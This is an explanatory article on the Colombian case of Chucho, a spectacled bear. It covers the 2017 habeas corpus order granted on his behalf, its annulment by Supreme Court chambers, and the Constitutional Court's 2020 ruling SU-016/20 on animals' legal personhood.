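# The habeas corpus case of Chucho the bear and the limits of legal personhood for non-humans

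## What happened to Chucho, and what legal routes were open to him?

The Chucho case is a Colombian legal dispute over whether a court can use habeas corpus to protect an animal. Habeas corpus is a fast procedure in which a judge decides whether a detention is lawful and can order release. In June 2017 the environmental authorities moved Chucho, a spectacled bear, from a forest reserve in the Andes to the zoo in Barranquilla, on the Caribbean coast, and a lawyer filed for habeas corpus on his behalf. A Supreme Court judge granted it in July 2017. Two other chambers of the same court annulled that order within three months, and in January 2020 the Constitutional Court, which is separate from the Supreme Court, confirmed the annulment. The case has since become a reference point in arguments about whether non-humans can have legal rights.

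### A life in captivity

The spectacled or Andean bear (*Tremarctos ornatus*) is the only bear native to South America. It lives along the Andes from Venezuela to Bolivia, and conservationists class it as vulnerable to extinction. Chucho never lived in the wild. He and his sister Clarita were born in captivity at La Planada, a nature reserve in the southern department of Nariño. Nobody documented the birth, so his age is an estimate. According to the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia SU016/20* (2020, also cited as SU-016/20), he spent four years at La Planada and then about 18 at Río Blanco, a reserve near the city of Manizales. That would make him about 22 when he went to the zoo.

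The two bears went to Río Blanco as part of a programme to rebuild the Andean bear population, but they produced no cubs because the programme had paired a brother with his sister. Judge Luis Armando Tolosa Villabona recounts this history in his order granting the writ, the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AHC4806-2017* (2017). The Corte Suprema de Justicia's *Radicación n.° 47924* (2017) records that Fundazoo, the foundation that runs Barranquilla Zoo, later told the court's Labour Chamber that the local water company, Aguas de Manizales, had never carried out the programme.

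Río Blanco covers some 4,900 hectares of high Andean forest and moorland, but the bears were kept in a small enclosure. Corpocaldas, the regional environmental authority in charge of them, described it as half a city block surrounded by mesh, barbed wire and an electric fence. Aguas de Manizales fed and looked after the bears under Corpocaldas's supervision.

Accounts of that care conflict. According to the 2017 order, Corpocaldas described a team of veterinarians, biologists and keepers in the habeas corpus proceedings. In the later proceedings before the Labour Chamber, Fundazoo quoted a technical opinion, also by Corpocaldas, that Chucho ate mostly dog food and that his only veterinarian had no experience with wildlife. Neither account is disinterested, since the first defended the authority's own record and the second helped to justify moving the bear. At a public hearing in 2019, however,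 Corpocaldas itself put the diet at two kilos of dog food with occasional vegetables.

Clarita died of cervical cancer about nine years before the case, and Chucho then lived alone. Those in charge of him described him as depressed, sedentary and passive, and he became so overweight that they feared sudden death. He also escaped, and the Colombian magazine Semana reported in *Chucho, the Spectacled Bear, Triumphs in the Supreme Court of Justice* (2017) that he ran off towards Manizales after losing his companion. Fundazoo considered the escapes dangerous to both people and the bear because he had learned to associate humans with food and water.

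The move took about six months to arrange. In December 2016 Fundazoo wrote to the country's environmental authorities, offering to house a spectacled bear that was unfit for release. Corpocaldas replied on 24 February 2017 that it could hand over Chucho if the zoo supplied a management plan, which Fundazoo sent on 8 March. A technical opinion of 5 April found the transfer viable, Corpocaldas issued the transport permit on 13 June, and the formal handover followed on 16 June. Corpocaldas hoped the move would give Chucho better care and the company of a female already at the zoo, and thought he might still breed.

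### What the petition asked for

Luis Domingo Gómez Maldonado, a lawyer with no official role in the bear's care, filed for habeas corpus on the day of the handover, according to the Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 03* (2020), the press release that announced SU-016/20. He filed as an *agente oficioso*, the Colombian legal term for someone who acts on behalf of another who cannot act for himself.

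Gómez asked the court to order Corpocaldas to transfer Chucho permanently to La Planada, the reserve where the bear's life had begun. The petition sought semi-captivity, meaning life in a large fenced area in or near natural habitat, under human care. It did not seek release into the wild, though popular accounts often speak of a bear seeking his freedom. Specialists later agreed that a bear raised in captivity could not survive in the wild. At the 2019 hearing Gómez was still asking for the same kind of place, close to the bear's natural surroundings and with veterinary care. Much of the dispute therefore concerned the degree of confinement. Justice Diana Fajardo Rivera, who dissented in 2020, put the space at Río Blanco at more than 2,500 square metres and the space at the zoo at roughly 200.

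Gómez made three arguments. First, the zoo condemned Chucho to permanent captivity, although Congress had made eradicating captivity a principle of animal protection. Second, Colombian law offered no suitable procedure for the urgent removal of an animal that had spent its life in a reserve. Third, a court in Argentina had already granted habeas corpus to a captive chimpanzee (Cecilia, whom a judge in Mendoza sent to a sanctuary in Brazil in 2016). The choice of procedure depends on the second argument. Testing it requires establishing first a bear's status in Colombian law, and then which procedures a court could have made available to Chucho.

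### Human beings, legal persons and subjects of rights

"Human being" is a biological description. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights, and it need not be human. A company, for example, can own land, sign contracts and sue. Colombian courts use "subject of rights" (*sujeto de derechos*) to mean a holder of rights, as opposed to a thing that the law merely protects, such as a listed building, which holds no right against its owner. They have also applied the phrase to parts of nature. One university legal clinic that supported the habeas corpus petition cited rulings on the Atrato and Amazon rivers and on the Pisba moorland.

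An entity can have legal rights without having a right to liberty. A company has a right to a fair procedure, but as the Labour Chamber pointed out, it cannot file for habeas corpus because it has no personal liberty to lose. The same could be true of animals. Two of the legal experts questioned at the Constitutional Court's hearing, Carlos Andrés Contreras and Natalia Rodríguez Uribe, said that animals can be subjects of rights but that habeas corpus is the wrong procedure for them. Rejecting habeas corpus for a bear therefore does not settle whether the bear has rights.

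### Sentient beings and goods

Before the case, Colombian law treated animals as property but also gave them some protection from harm. The Civil Code of 1873 classes them as goods, mostly movable ones, so people can own and sell them. Law 84 of 1989, the animal protection statute, imposed a general duty not to harm them, with exceptions for practices including bullfighting and cockfighting.

Congress then passed Law 1774 of 2016, which amended the Civil Code to recognise animals as sentient beings, meaning they can have experiences that feel good or bad. The law made certain acts of cruelty a crime and set minimum standards of welfare. Animals must not go hungry or thirsty, suffer unjustified pain or discomfort, fall ill through neglect, or live in fear or stress, and they must be able to behave naturally. The last standard is the hardest to meet in a cage, because wild Andean bears range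 over long distances every day and climb for their food. But Congress kept zoos lawful and did not remove the classification of animals as goods.

Someone soon challenged that classification as unconstitutional, arguing that it treated feeling creatures like stones or books. The Constitutional Court disagreed in judgment C-467 of 2016. It reasoned that the Civil Code's articles determine which rules of ownership and sale apply to animals, not what animals are, and that other laws govern how people must treat them. Animals could therefore be both property and sentient beings, and their sentience limited what an owner may do.

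The judgment bears only narrowly on Chucho, because wild fauna in Colombia belongs to the nation and he was never private property. SU-016/20 also treats wild animals as generally not merchandise. Corpocaldas gave the zoo custody of him. C-467 still mattered to the case because the Court had accepted that sentience creates legal duties towards animals without concluding that it makes them subjects of rights. The Labour Chamber later described animals' position as intermediate between subject and object of law.

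### What each procedure could do for a bear

Article 30 of the 1991 Constitution allows anyone who believes their detention is unlawful to apply for habeas corpus to any judge, at any time, in person or through somebody else. This meant a person could file on Chucho's behalf. The judge must decide within 36 hours. Law 1095 of 2006, which regulates the procedure, defines habeas corpus as a fundamental right and an action that protects "personal liberty". The judge can inspect the case file, question the prison's director and interview the detainee. If the detention is unlawful, the judge issues a final order for immediate release.

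The procedure reaches beyond police cells. People have used it against military service, against detention by indigenous authorities and against private individuals who hold others. Its attraction for an animal is speed, which counts for a good deal when the animal is old. Its weakness is that the same speed leaves almost no room for expert evidence on diet, stress or climate, and the law provides for release, with no stage at which the judge could look for a suitable reserve and check on the animal afterwards. (In Chucho's case even the speed failed: the Manizales tribunal admitted the petition on 16 June and ruled on 13 July.)

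The tutela is the general Colombian action for protecting fundamental rights, but habeas corpus applies instead when the aim is to free someone from unlawful detention. Shortly before Chucho's case, the Constitutional Court had ruled out the tutela for animals in judgment T-095 of 2016. It held that the constitutional duty to protect animal welfare does not give animals a fundamental right, and that nobody can enforce the duty by tutela, because the interest at stake is diffuse and belongs to no individual.

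A tutela can, very exceptionally, be used to challenge a court decision, including a grant of habeas corpus, if the decision is manifestly unreasonable or fraudulent. Fundazoo, which as a legal person had a fundamental right to due process, filed a tutela arguing that the 2017 order had violated that right. The foundation could therefore use a tutela to try to keep the bear, but nobody could use one to assert a right of the bear's own. Fundazoo's tutela also brought the case to the Constitutional Court, which has the power to review tutela rulings.

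That left the popular action, a lawsuit that protects collective interests such as the environment. The Manizales tribunal recommended it to Gómez. Unlike habeas corpus, it allows time to gather evidence, and under Law 472 of 1998 a judge can order interim measures while the case runs, so urgency alone does not rule it out. According to the Constitutional Court's press release, Justice Fajardo objected that the popular action protects the environment as something the whole community shares, and that the confinement of one captive bear may not affect the environment. She added that a lawsuit could take years and end too late to help Chucho. Her objection is serious, but Gómez did not bring a popular action, so no judge had to decide whether one bear's welfare counts as a collective interest.

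Besides these three routes, Gómez could have asked Corpocaldas to intervene or challenged the legality of the permit that gave the zoo custody. The police can also seize a mistreated animal without a prior court order, although this power is better suited to cases of beating or starvation than to a dispute over where a bear should live. In SU-016/20, the Constitutional Court conceded much of Gómez's argument on the main point, acknowledging that Colombia had no judicial procedure designed for disputes about the welfare of animals in lawful captivity.

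### The five decisions

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2017 | Civil and Family Chamber, Superior Tribunal of Manizales | Declared the habeas corpus petition inadmissible |
| 26 July 2017 | Judge Tolosa, Civil Chamber of the Supreme Court (the 2017 order) | Granted habeas corpus and ordered a transfer to semi-captivity, with Río Blanco as the preferred destination |
| 16 August 2017 | Labour Chamber of the Supreme Court | Granted Fundazoo's tutela and annulled the habeas corpus proceedings |
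| 10 October 2017 | Criminal Chamber of the Supreme Court | Confirmed the Labour Chamber's ruling |
| 23 January 2020 | Constitutional Court (SU-016/20) | Confirmed both tutela rulings |

The Constitutional Court's account of the facts in SU-016/20 gives different dates, placing the Manizales decision on 17 June, the Labour Chamber's on 4 August and the Criminal Chamber's on 1 September. The English translation, the Constitutional Court of Colombia's *Judgement SU016/20* (2020), repeats all three. The original rulings show that the Manizales decision was made on 13 July and that 4 August was only the day the Labour Chamber admitted Fundazoo's tutela. The opening and the operative part of SU-016/20 date the Labour Chamber's decision to 16 August and the Criminal Chamber's to 10 October.

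The Nonhuman Rights Project (2021), an American organisation that brings habeas corpus cases for animals, made a more consequential error about who undid the 2017 order. It told a New York court that the Constitutional Court had "voted to reverse" it. The Labour Chamber had in fact annulled the order three weeks after Judge Tolosa signed it, so it was no longer in force by January 2020. The late publication of the full judgment may have contributed to the error. The judgment appeared on the Constitutional Court's website only on 13 March 2021, almost fourteen months after the press release.

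## Why did a Supreme Court judge grant the writ in 2017?

The Manizales tribunal had refused the petition, reasoning that animals have no fundamental rights for habeas corpus to protect. Gómez appealed, and Judge Tolosa of the Supreme Court's Civil Chamber in Bogotá reversed the refusal in a 35-page order. Most of the order concerns philosophy, ecology and the legal status of animals, and he turned to Chucho's own situation only on page 28.

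### A decision by one judge

Tolosa decided the appeal alone. Under article 7 of the Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1095 de 2006* (2006), the habeas corpus statute, an appeal against a refusal goes to the next court up, which has three working days to rule. If that court has several members, one of them prepares and decides the appeal without the chamber's approval, and the law treats that member as an individual judge. Only Tolosa signed the order. However, he sometimes wrote as though for the whole chamber, and he closed with the formula the Supreme Court uses when it gives judgment. Later accounts often credit the decision to the Civil Chamber, as the Constitutional Court of Colombia did in SU-016/20.

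The order bound the zoo and the authorities as a decision of the full chamber would have. The statute allows no appeal against a grant of habeas corpus, so Fundazoo had to challenge the order by tutela. Tolosa, a Supreme Court judge, called animals subjects of rights, but his colleagues did not vote on that view, so the order carried less weight as a statement of Colombian law than a full-chamber decision would have. Attributing the view to the Supreme Court as a body is therefore misleading.

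### The argument in five steps

Tolosa began with concessions that could have supported the opposite result. In the Spanish text of the Corte Suprema de Justicia order, he accepted that there are suitable judicial remedies for animals besides habeas corpus and the tutela, such as the popular action. He then quoted judgment T-095 of 2016, which denies animals fundamental rights. He did not explain why that judgment should not govern the case, or why a popular action would have been inadequate for Chucho.

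Instead he argued that the law must give up its human-centred view of nature. He proposed an "ecocentric-anthropic" view, in which humans are the chief guardians of nature and no longer treat it as an object for their use. His reasoning from there comes down to five steps:

1. The law already gives rights to companies and associations, which are lifeless legal fictions, so a holder of rights need not be human.
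2. Animals are alive and can feel, which gives them a stronger claim to rights than a fiction has.
3. A holder of rights need not owe duties in return. Animals can have rights without duties, and humans act as their guardians and representatives.
4. Animals' rights are the ones that suit their species, and they include freedom and a natural life with as little suffering as possible.
5. Habeas corpus exists to protect the liberty of people, but it is not incompatible with protecting animals. Any citizen can therefore use it to demand an animal's care or its return to a natural habitat, provided the judge weighs the circumstances of each case.

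### What the comparison with companies proves

The comparison with companies shows that a legal person need not be human, but not that a judge must create a new kind of legal person. Legislators allow companies to hold rights because it is useful for a business to own property and be liable for debts in its own name. Companies do not get this status by being alive or having feelings, so the fact that a bear is alive is not, on its own, a reason to extend the status to the bear. The case for doing so has to rest on what rights would do for the bear and why that matters.

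The case also raised the question of whether courts or Congress should decide if animals are subjects of rights. Congress had stopped short of calling them that in Law 1774, passed the year before. Baquero Riveros (2018), in *La libertad para “Chucho”, el oso andino de anteojos*, welcomed the order but accepted that the judge might be intruding on the legislature's powers. This objection is serious but not conclusive, since the Constitutional Court had recognised the Atrato river as a subject of rights without waiting for Congress.

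Tolosa did not cite the Atrato ruling. His best Colombian authority was judgment C-041 of 2017, in which the Constitutional Court spoke of protecting the elements of nature as individual subjects of rights because they are living beings. That passage conflicts with T-095, and he quoted both without trying to reconcile them. He was similarly careless with judgment C-467 of 2016, quoting its finding that animals are both sentient beings and goods, then writing a few pages later that Law 1774 had classed them as sentient beings "and not as things".

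### Rights without duties

Tolosa's argument was stronger where he separated rights from duties. Courts in the United States had rejected legal personhood for animals by reasoning that rights and duties go together, as in a contract. In their commentary *Habea(r)s Corpus*, the constitutional lawyers Stucki and Herrera (2017) noted that Tolosa expressly departed from this view. He considered it selfish and reductive to demand reciprocity from beings so different from humans, and described people as the animals' guardians and *agentes oficiosos*, the role in which Gómez had filed.

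Ordinary law supports the judge to some extent, because a newborn child has rights but no duties. Companies do not support his argument, since they owe duties such as paying taxes and honouring contracts. A critic can reply to the example of the child that most children later take on duties, which no bear ever will. Even if that reply fails, the argument shows only that a lack of duties does not disqualify a being from having rights, and does not show that the being has any.

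### Suffering or human survival

Tolosa gave two positive arguments for animal rights. The first was that the law protects animals because they can feel and suffer, so they must be subjects of rights. The second was that recognising rights in nature would help to stop people destroying the environment they depend on to survive.

He moved between the two without settling on either. At one point he refused to base the change on animals' pain, which he associated with trivial sentimentality. Yet he based the right to freedom on the capacity to suffer, then added that the essential purpose was to conserve "our habitat".

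The choice matters because the two grounds cover different beings. Suffering covers pigs and laboratory rats as well as bears, but only the ecological ground covers a forest. The ecological ground also covers Andean bears as a species, because they spread seeds and open up the woodland by breaking branches. Tolosa described this at some length, and added that Bogotá draws much of its water from a park where the bears still live. But Chucho, an ageing bear who lives behind a fence and has no cubs, contributes little to this. So although ecology is a good reason to protect wild bears, it is a poor reason to move Chucho, whose claim depends almost entirely on his own welfare.

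Tolosa blurred the difference by counting trees, and even nature itself, as sentient beings. Baquero Riveros thought Tolosa's reasoning was still human-centred, even though he attacked human-centred thinking, because he valued animals mainly as part of an environment that people need. Baquero Riveros would have preferred an argument based on the value animals have in themselves.

### Farm and laboratory animals

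Tolosa also assured his readers that rights for animals would not hold back agro-industry, medical progress, ethical biotechnology or the food supply, and he rejected what he called "senseless vegetarianism". But if sentience gives an animal a right to freedom, cattle and mice have that right too, since they also feel, and Tolosa gave no reason except human need for setting it aside. Baquero Riveros doubted whether the judge would have reached the same result for an animal used in farming, experiments or entertainment.

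Part of the exemption may be defensible. The philosopher Paula Casal told the Constitutional Court's hearing in 2019 that animals can be subjects of rights and that habeas corpus is appropriate for them. Someone who agrees with her can reply that the rights to liberty and life have different grounds. Every day, confinement frustrates an animal's interest in moving about and behaving naturally. On some views, whether a painless death wrongs an animal depends on whether it has any conception of its own future. A bear or a cow could then have a right not to be caged without a right not to be killed, and freeing Chucho would not commit anyone to closing the slaughterhouses.

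The distinction does not justify everything Tolosa exempted, however, because intensive farms and laboratories confine animals as well as killing them, often more tightly than a zoo does. A right to liberty would apply to a caged hen before the question of slaughter arose.

### From welfare to liberty

Tolosa argued that rights should suit the species. He wrote that he was not proposing separate courts, universities or Olympic Games for bulls and parrots. To determine which rights a bear has, he turned to the welfare standards in Law 1774.

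None of those standards is a right not to be confined. In *A writ of habeas corpus granted to Chucho, the bear*, Padilla Villarraga, a spokeswoman for the animal rights organisation AnimaNaturalis, tried to link them to such a right. She read the order as treating unjustified captivity as the loss of one of the five "freedoms" that define animal welfare. That reading uses "freedom" in two senses. In animal welfare, it mostly means the absence of particular harms, which a good enclosure might provide. Habeas corpus concerns whether anyone may lawfully confine the detainee at all, however comfortable the conditions.

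Tolosa used both senses when he wrote that the law must reject all captivity but then ordered a better form of captivity for Chucho. He concluded only that habeas corpus was "not incompatible" with protecting animals, which is weaker than showing that the law makes it available to them. This gap is more noticeable because he had already accepted that other suitable remedies existed.

Stucki and Herrera thought the order's reasoning might seem underdeveloped and partly incoherent, perhaps because a habeas corpus judge has so little time, but that sound arguments could support its conclusions. Their assessment is fair for the claim that animals can hold rights, but too generous for the use of habeas corpus, which the order barely defends.

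### Cecilia and the 1977 declaration

Gómez had relied on one precedent for that choice, the 2016 Mendoza ruling on Cecilia, a chimpanzee of about 30 in the city's zoo. According to one of the separate opinions in the Constitutional Court of Colombia's judgment, those who filed Cecilia's case said her physical and mental health was deteriorating rapidly because the zoo kept her in deplorable conditions.

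The Mendoza judge found it incoherent for the law to call animals things and also make cruelty to them a crime. She drew on Jeremy Bentham's view that the capacity for pleasure and pain gives a being moral standing, and on the Argentine jurist Eugenio Raúl Zaffaroni's account of nature as a subject of rights. She also reasoned that the welfare of the chimpanzee, Cecilia, was a collective value because Cecilia belonged to the community's natural heritage. Simply releasing Cecilia would not have helped her, and Argentina had no suitable sanctuary, so the judge ordered her transfer to one in Brazil.

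The two decisions have much in common, including that both combined sentience with ecology and ordered the animal moved to another form of human care. But the Mendoza ruling was narrower in two respects. The Argentine judge recognised primates as holders of non-human rights and disclaimed any attempt to make all animals persons, whereas Tolosa's reasoning extended to animals in general. The Argentine judge also used habeas corpus because neither provincial nor national law provided a procedure for an animal in confinement. Tolosa could not give that reason, because he had conceded that Colombia had suitable alternatives. He recorded the Mendoza ruling among Gómez's arguments but did not analyse it, and as a foreign trial court's decision it could not have bound him.

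He gave far more space to the Universal Declaration of Animal Rights, which he quoted article by article. He attributed it to the International League of Animal Rights in 1977 and said the United Nations later approved it. That claim is doubtful, and he cited no resolution for it. He next mentioned the World Charter for Nature, which the General Assembly did adopt, as Resolution 37/7 of 1982. Baquero Riveros describes the animal rights declaration as a non-binding guide.

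The declaration also conflicted with Tolosa's own position. Article 4 treats any deprivation of a wild animal's freedom as a violation of its rights, which would rule out semi-captivity. Article 8 condemns painful experiments even for medical purposes, but Tolosa promised not to interfere with medical research.

### The facts and the remedy

On the facts, Tolosa relied on information the authorities had failed to provide. According to the Corte Suprema de Justicia order, nobody had submitted or explained any scientific study that justified moving the bear. Nobody had described the conditions in which the zoo would keep him or said whether captivity or semi-captivity suited an animal of his age, weight and habits. The judge also had not received the relocation protocol that a 2010 environment ministry resolution requires before an authority decides the fate of a wild animal.

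The difference in altitude also troubled him. Río Blanco lies between 2,300 and 3,800 metres above sea level, while Barranquilla, at the mouth of the Magdalena River, is near sea level. The government guide he cited lists the species' most suitable habitats as Andean forest between 1,000 and 2,700 metres and moorland between 3,200 and 4,200 metres. The authorities had not addressed whether the move to a lower altitude might harm Chucho's health.

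These were reasonable questions, but Tolosa did not find that the zoo was harming the bear, and evidence about Chucho's condition there came only in the later proceedings. In an ordinary habeas corpus case, the lack of a justification for detention can be enough because the alternative is freedom, but Chucho's alternative was another enclosure. Doubts about the zoo did not show that the reserve was better, and Tolosa recorded the authorities' explanation that they could not guarantee the bear's health and welfare at Río Blanco.

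He still made it the preferred destination, calling it the bear's home of 18 years, although elsewhere in the order he said the bear had lived there for more than 22. Gómez had asked for La Planada. Tolosa gave Fundazoo, Corpocaldas, Aguas de Manizales, the national parks agency and the environment ministry 30 days from the date the order became final to agree on and arrange the transfer. The order required that Chucho live in "full and dignified" semi-captivity, but set no minimum enclosure size and no requirements for diet or veterinary care. Tolosa left supervision to the Manizales tribunal, which had considered habeas corpus the wrong procedure.

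## Why was the writ annulled, and what did the Constitutional Court leave undecided?

Fundazoo filed its tutela on 2 August 2017, a week after Judge Tolosa signed the order. According to the Corte Constitucional's later summary, the foundation alleged what Colombian lawyers call a procedural, a factual and a substantive defect. The alleged procedural defect was that Tolosa had used habeas corpus, which protects people's liberty, for a petition seeking better living conditions for a bear. The alleged factual defect was that he had ignored evidence that the zoo was treating Chucho well. The alleged substantive defect was that he had applied the wrong law by treating animals, like humans, as subjects of rights. A procedural defect is absolute when the error is serious enough to void the decision, such as using the wrong procedure altogether.

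### The two tutela rulings

Under the Supreme Court's rules, a tutela against a judge of one chamber goes to the next chamber in alphabetical order, and any appeal goes to the remaining one. Fundazoo's case therefore went from the Labour Chamber (*Laboral*) to the Criminal Chamber (*Penal*), and Tolosa's colleagues in the Civil Chamber never reviewed his order.

In *STL12651-2017* (2017), the Corte Suprema's Labour Chamber found a breach of due process flagrant enough to justify undoing a habeas corpus decision. Under the habeas corpus statute, judges must apply the *pro homine* principle, choosing the reading of the law that most favours human beings and their dignity. The chamber concluded that the procedure is available only to an identifiable human individual.

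The chamber noted that companies are legal persons but cannot use habeas corpus. This comparison gives its position little support, because a bear, unlike a company, can be physically confined. The chamber's argument therefore depends on the link between habeas corpus and human dignity.

The chamber also called it an "oxymoron" to order semi-captivity through a procedure that exists to free people. But the Constitutional Court later listed, among the normal uses of habeas corpus, the case of a prisoner who has been granted house arrest but is still in prison. In that case, too, the judge moves someone from one form of confinement to a milder one. The difference is that the prisoner, unlike Chucho, already has a decision entitling him to the milder form.

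The Labour Chamber found a substantive defect and an absolute procedural defect. It added that Chucho could not be a party to any case, and it annulled the entire habeas corpus proceedings, including the Manizales tribunal's refusal. In its view, the way to defend animals from abuse was to enforce people's duties towards them, through popular actions or preventive seizure, rather than to call animals persons.

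On appeal, the Criminal Chamber agreed, for much the same reasons the Constitutional Court had given in T-095 for ruling out the tutela for animals. The Constitutional Court then selected the case for review.

### Was Chucho better off at the zoo?

The Constitutional Court began gathering evidence in September 2018. The figures below come mainly from Fundazoo and Corpocaldas, which both had reason to defend the move.

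| | Río Blanco | Barranquilla Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| Diet | Mostly dog food, with some fruit, carrot and sugar, and a cow's leg every 20 days | Over 60% fruit and vegetables, 14% dog food and 4% meat, plus oats and a supplement |
| Veterinary care | Occasional, from a vet with no wildlife experience | Three vets with wildlife experience |
| Company | None after Clarita's death | A female of his species |
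| Space | About 2,720 m² | About 205 m², shared with the female |

The zoo had some independent support. Officials from the environmental authority for Atlántico, the department around Barranquilla, inspected it in September 2018 with a representative of the Procuraduría, the state body that oversees public officials. They found Chucho healthy and calm, with a suitable diet and an adequate enclosure.

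The evidence on space favoured Río Blanco. Even Corpocaldas, which considered the zoo the best place for him, said the enclosure needed another 94.5 m² to give each bear the 150 m² that specialists recommended, which means it was almost a third too small for two bears. Corpoguavio, another regional environmental authority, called the enclosure inadequate, putting its area at only 175 m² and objecting to the concrete walls and lack of vegetation. However, Corpoguavio was relying on Fundazoo's written report, and the officials who visited recorded plants and shade. Corpoguavio also condemned the conditions at Río Blanco.

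The specialists agreed that Chucho could not survive in the wild, but that did not settle whether he should go to a reserve. Daniel Rodríguez, an expert on the species, advised leaving him at the zoo. He said Colombia had no site that qualified as semi-captivity for bears, and that another anaesthetic could endanger an old animal whose kidneys and liver nobody had monitored.

Paula Casal, the philosopher who had defended habeas corpus for animals, replied that a patient's recovery in hospital is no reason to keep the patient there for life. She argued that Río Blanco could improve the diet and bring in a female, whereas a few more metres of space would still leave Chucho in a cage. Her reply is a good answer to the argument about diet and company, but it does not address the risk of the journey.

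The Humboldt Institute, Colombia's biodiversity research body, recommended studying Chucho's behaviour and measuring stress hormones in his droppings. It also wanted to know how he responded to the climate and to being on display, which could not be judged from his good weight and healthy coat. Justice Fajardo concluded in 2020 that the Court still lacked enough evidence to say whether he was better off in a reserve or a zoo.

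### The hearing of 8 August 2019

At a public hearing, the Court heard first from the two sides, then from specialists in Andean bear conservation, and finally from lawyers and philosophers on animal protection. Steven Wise, founder of the Nonhuman Rights Project, introduced the last part. He argued that a judge could recognise an animal as a legal person with a single right, without giving it every right humans have.

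The Court tabulated the views of the ten speakers who followed. Nine said animals can be subjects of rights, but only five endorsed habeas corpus for them, while three opposed it and two gave no answer. All three opponents wanted new procedures for protecting animals, and none of the five supporters did. Most speakers were therefore choosing between adapting an old procedure and creating a new one. The count does not measure legal opinion in general, because several speakers specialised in animal law and one represented an animal rights organisation.

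Iván Garzón, of the Universidad de La Sabana, was the only speaker who denied that animals can be subjects of rights. He argued that rights belong only to humans because only they have language, reason and free will, and he attributed similar behaviour in animals to instinct. He warned that extending rights further would place excessive burdens on others and trivialise existing rights. He still wanted a fast, free administrative procedure to protect endangered animals that resolved doubts in the animal's favour.

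Macarena Montes, an expert in animal law, pointed out that the law also recognises people who will never be able to take on obligations, such as those in a vegetative state. Her example is harder to answer than that of a newborn, who will probably acquire the capacities Garzón listed. Garzón could reply that rights depend on belonging to the human species, but then the capacities would no longer explain who has rights.

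Anne Peters, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law in Heidelberg, rejected the search for one decisive capacity. She treated personhood as a cluster concept, meaning that no single property is necessary or sufficient for it. Various factors place a being nearer to the centre or the edge of the concept, and which factors matter depends on the purpose of the right. The relevant factor is Chucho's physical needs if the right is meant to prevent suffering, or how endangered his species is if the right is meant to protect the species. The right could also be meant to express the value of the ecosystem.

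Peters's approach can cover companies, rivers and bears without treating them as alike. But it gives a judge little guidance when the factors conflict, as they do for a captive bear who can suffer but adds little to the survival of his species.

She was more precise about what a right to liberty would change. People would have to justify confining an animal, and might succeed, whereas without the right they may confine one unless some rule forbids it. Tolosa and the Constitutional Court differed in a similar way. He granted the writ because the authorities had not justified the move, while the Court started from the fact that they had authorised it.

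### The reasoning in SU-016/20

The Court first held that Colombian law protects wild animals both as parts of an ecosystem and as sentient individuals with a value of their own. Their protection as individuals includes a constitutional ban on mistreatment, though the Court said the ban's basis and scope were still being developed. It did not say whether having this value makes an animal a subject of rights.

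In section 5.2 of the judgment, which deals with the procedural complaint, the Court accepted that captivity in zoos raises a constitutional question and that confinement in small spaces can make Andean bears anxious and aggressive. It said Gómez might have turned to habeas corpus because no remedy was designed for such disputes, but it considered habeas corpus plainly unsuitable.

The first reason was the subject of the dispute. Gómez was challenging Chucho's living conditions in a zoo where the authorities had lawfully placed him, and the Court distinguished this from an unlawful loss of personal liberty. It reasoned that talk of "freeing" Chucho was only a comparison that used human terms for a different kind of problem.

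This is the weakest part of the judgment. The Court said that the zoo appeared to have met every legal requirement, but it did not address the relocation protocol that Tolosa had found missing. Official permission also does not normally end a habeas corpus inquiry, because a judge may have to decide whether the permission itself was lawful. The distinction between liberty and living conditions is not universal either. The Constitutional Court had noted that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognises a corrective form of habeas corpus that secures decent treatment for detainees, but it described the Colombian procedure as limited to the legality of the detention.

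The Court's other reasons were stronger, and would apply even if Chucho had a right to liberty. It reasoned that habeas corpus leaves no time for expert study and has no stage for finding a suitable home and following up. Disputes about captive wildlife also concern the public, and many organisations had taken part in the tutela proceedings.

The Court therefore found an absolute procedural defect. The rushed procedure had kept Fundazoo from fully defending itself against the claim that its zoo was harming the bear. The Court also considered the procedure bad for animal welfare because it did not allow an informed decision.

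### What the Court left open

In section 5.3 the Court declined to examine the other two complaints, that Tolosa lacked enough evidence and had applied the wrong law, because it had already ruled out habeas corpus. It therefore did not decide whether he was wrong to call animals subjects of rights, or whether Chucho should live in a zoo.

The operative part of SU-016/20 confirms the Labour and Criminal Chambers' two rulings for the reasons given in the judgment itself, which concern procedure. In section 5.5, the Court also described the chambers' conclusions, including their finding of a substantive defect, as reasonable, but it did not necessarily endorse their view of animals' status by doing so. The Labour Chamber found a substantive defect because the judges had applied habeas corpus rules to a case those rules did not cover. One can accept that finding and still believe that animals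 have other rights.

Carlos Alberto Chinchilla, a civil law professor, asked the Court to uphold the annulment, refuse to recognise Chucho as a subject of rights, and order the state to create remedies for animals as objects of special protection. The Court upheld the annulment but did not rule on animals' status or order new remedies. It only stressed the need to use existing procedures and to develop better ones.

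In the headline of its press release, the Corte Constitucional described liberty as a human right that "cannot be predicated of animals". This is broader than the judgment, in which the Court distinguished Chucho's situation from the loss of personal liberty but did not state that an animal can never have a right to liberty of any kind. Even the headline does not rule out other rights or legal personhood for animals.

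The press release also differs from the judgment on remedies. According to the press release, the routes open to Gómez included a popular action and a request to Corpocaldas, and the law contained tools specifically for protecting animals. In its reasoning in the full judgment, the Court did not recommend a popular action. Its example of an available lawsuit was a challenge to the permit for keeping the animal, and it conceded that this would address welfare only indirectly.

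### Fajardo's dissent

Justice Fajardo was in charge of the case and wrote a first draft of the judgment, but a large majority rejected it. Justice Luis Guillermo Guerrero Pérez wrote the judgment instead, and Fajardo dissented. She accused the majority of losing itself in a "labyrinth" of procedure. She argued that it had recognised animals' intrinsic value and the lack of a specific legal remedy, but had done nothing about either.

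She held that animals have legally protected interests that can be called rights, but not that these are fundamental rights or equal to those of humans. In her view, Chucho had a right to "animal liberty", meaning conditions that let him express his natural behaviour as fully as possible. She did not claim that every species has this right.

No procedure existed to protect that interest, so Fajardo proposed treating habeas corpus "as if" it had been made for the case and adjusting its rules to a bear's needs. A judge could then act quickly and still order a move to a suitable place. But the majority's practical objections would remain, because the more time and evidence a judge allows, the less the procedure resembles habeas corpus. Fajardo's definition of liberty is also close to the welfare standard that animals must be able to behave naturally. She replied that the petition was about freedom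 of movement, since the zoo had given Chucho less than a tenth of his former space.

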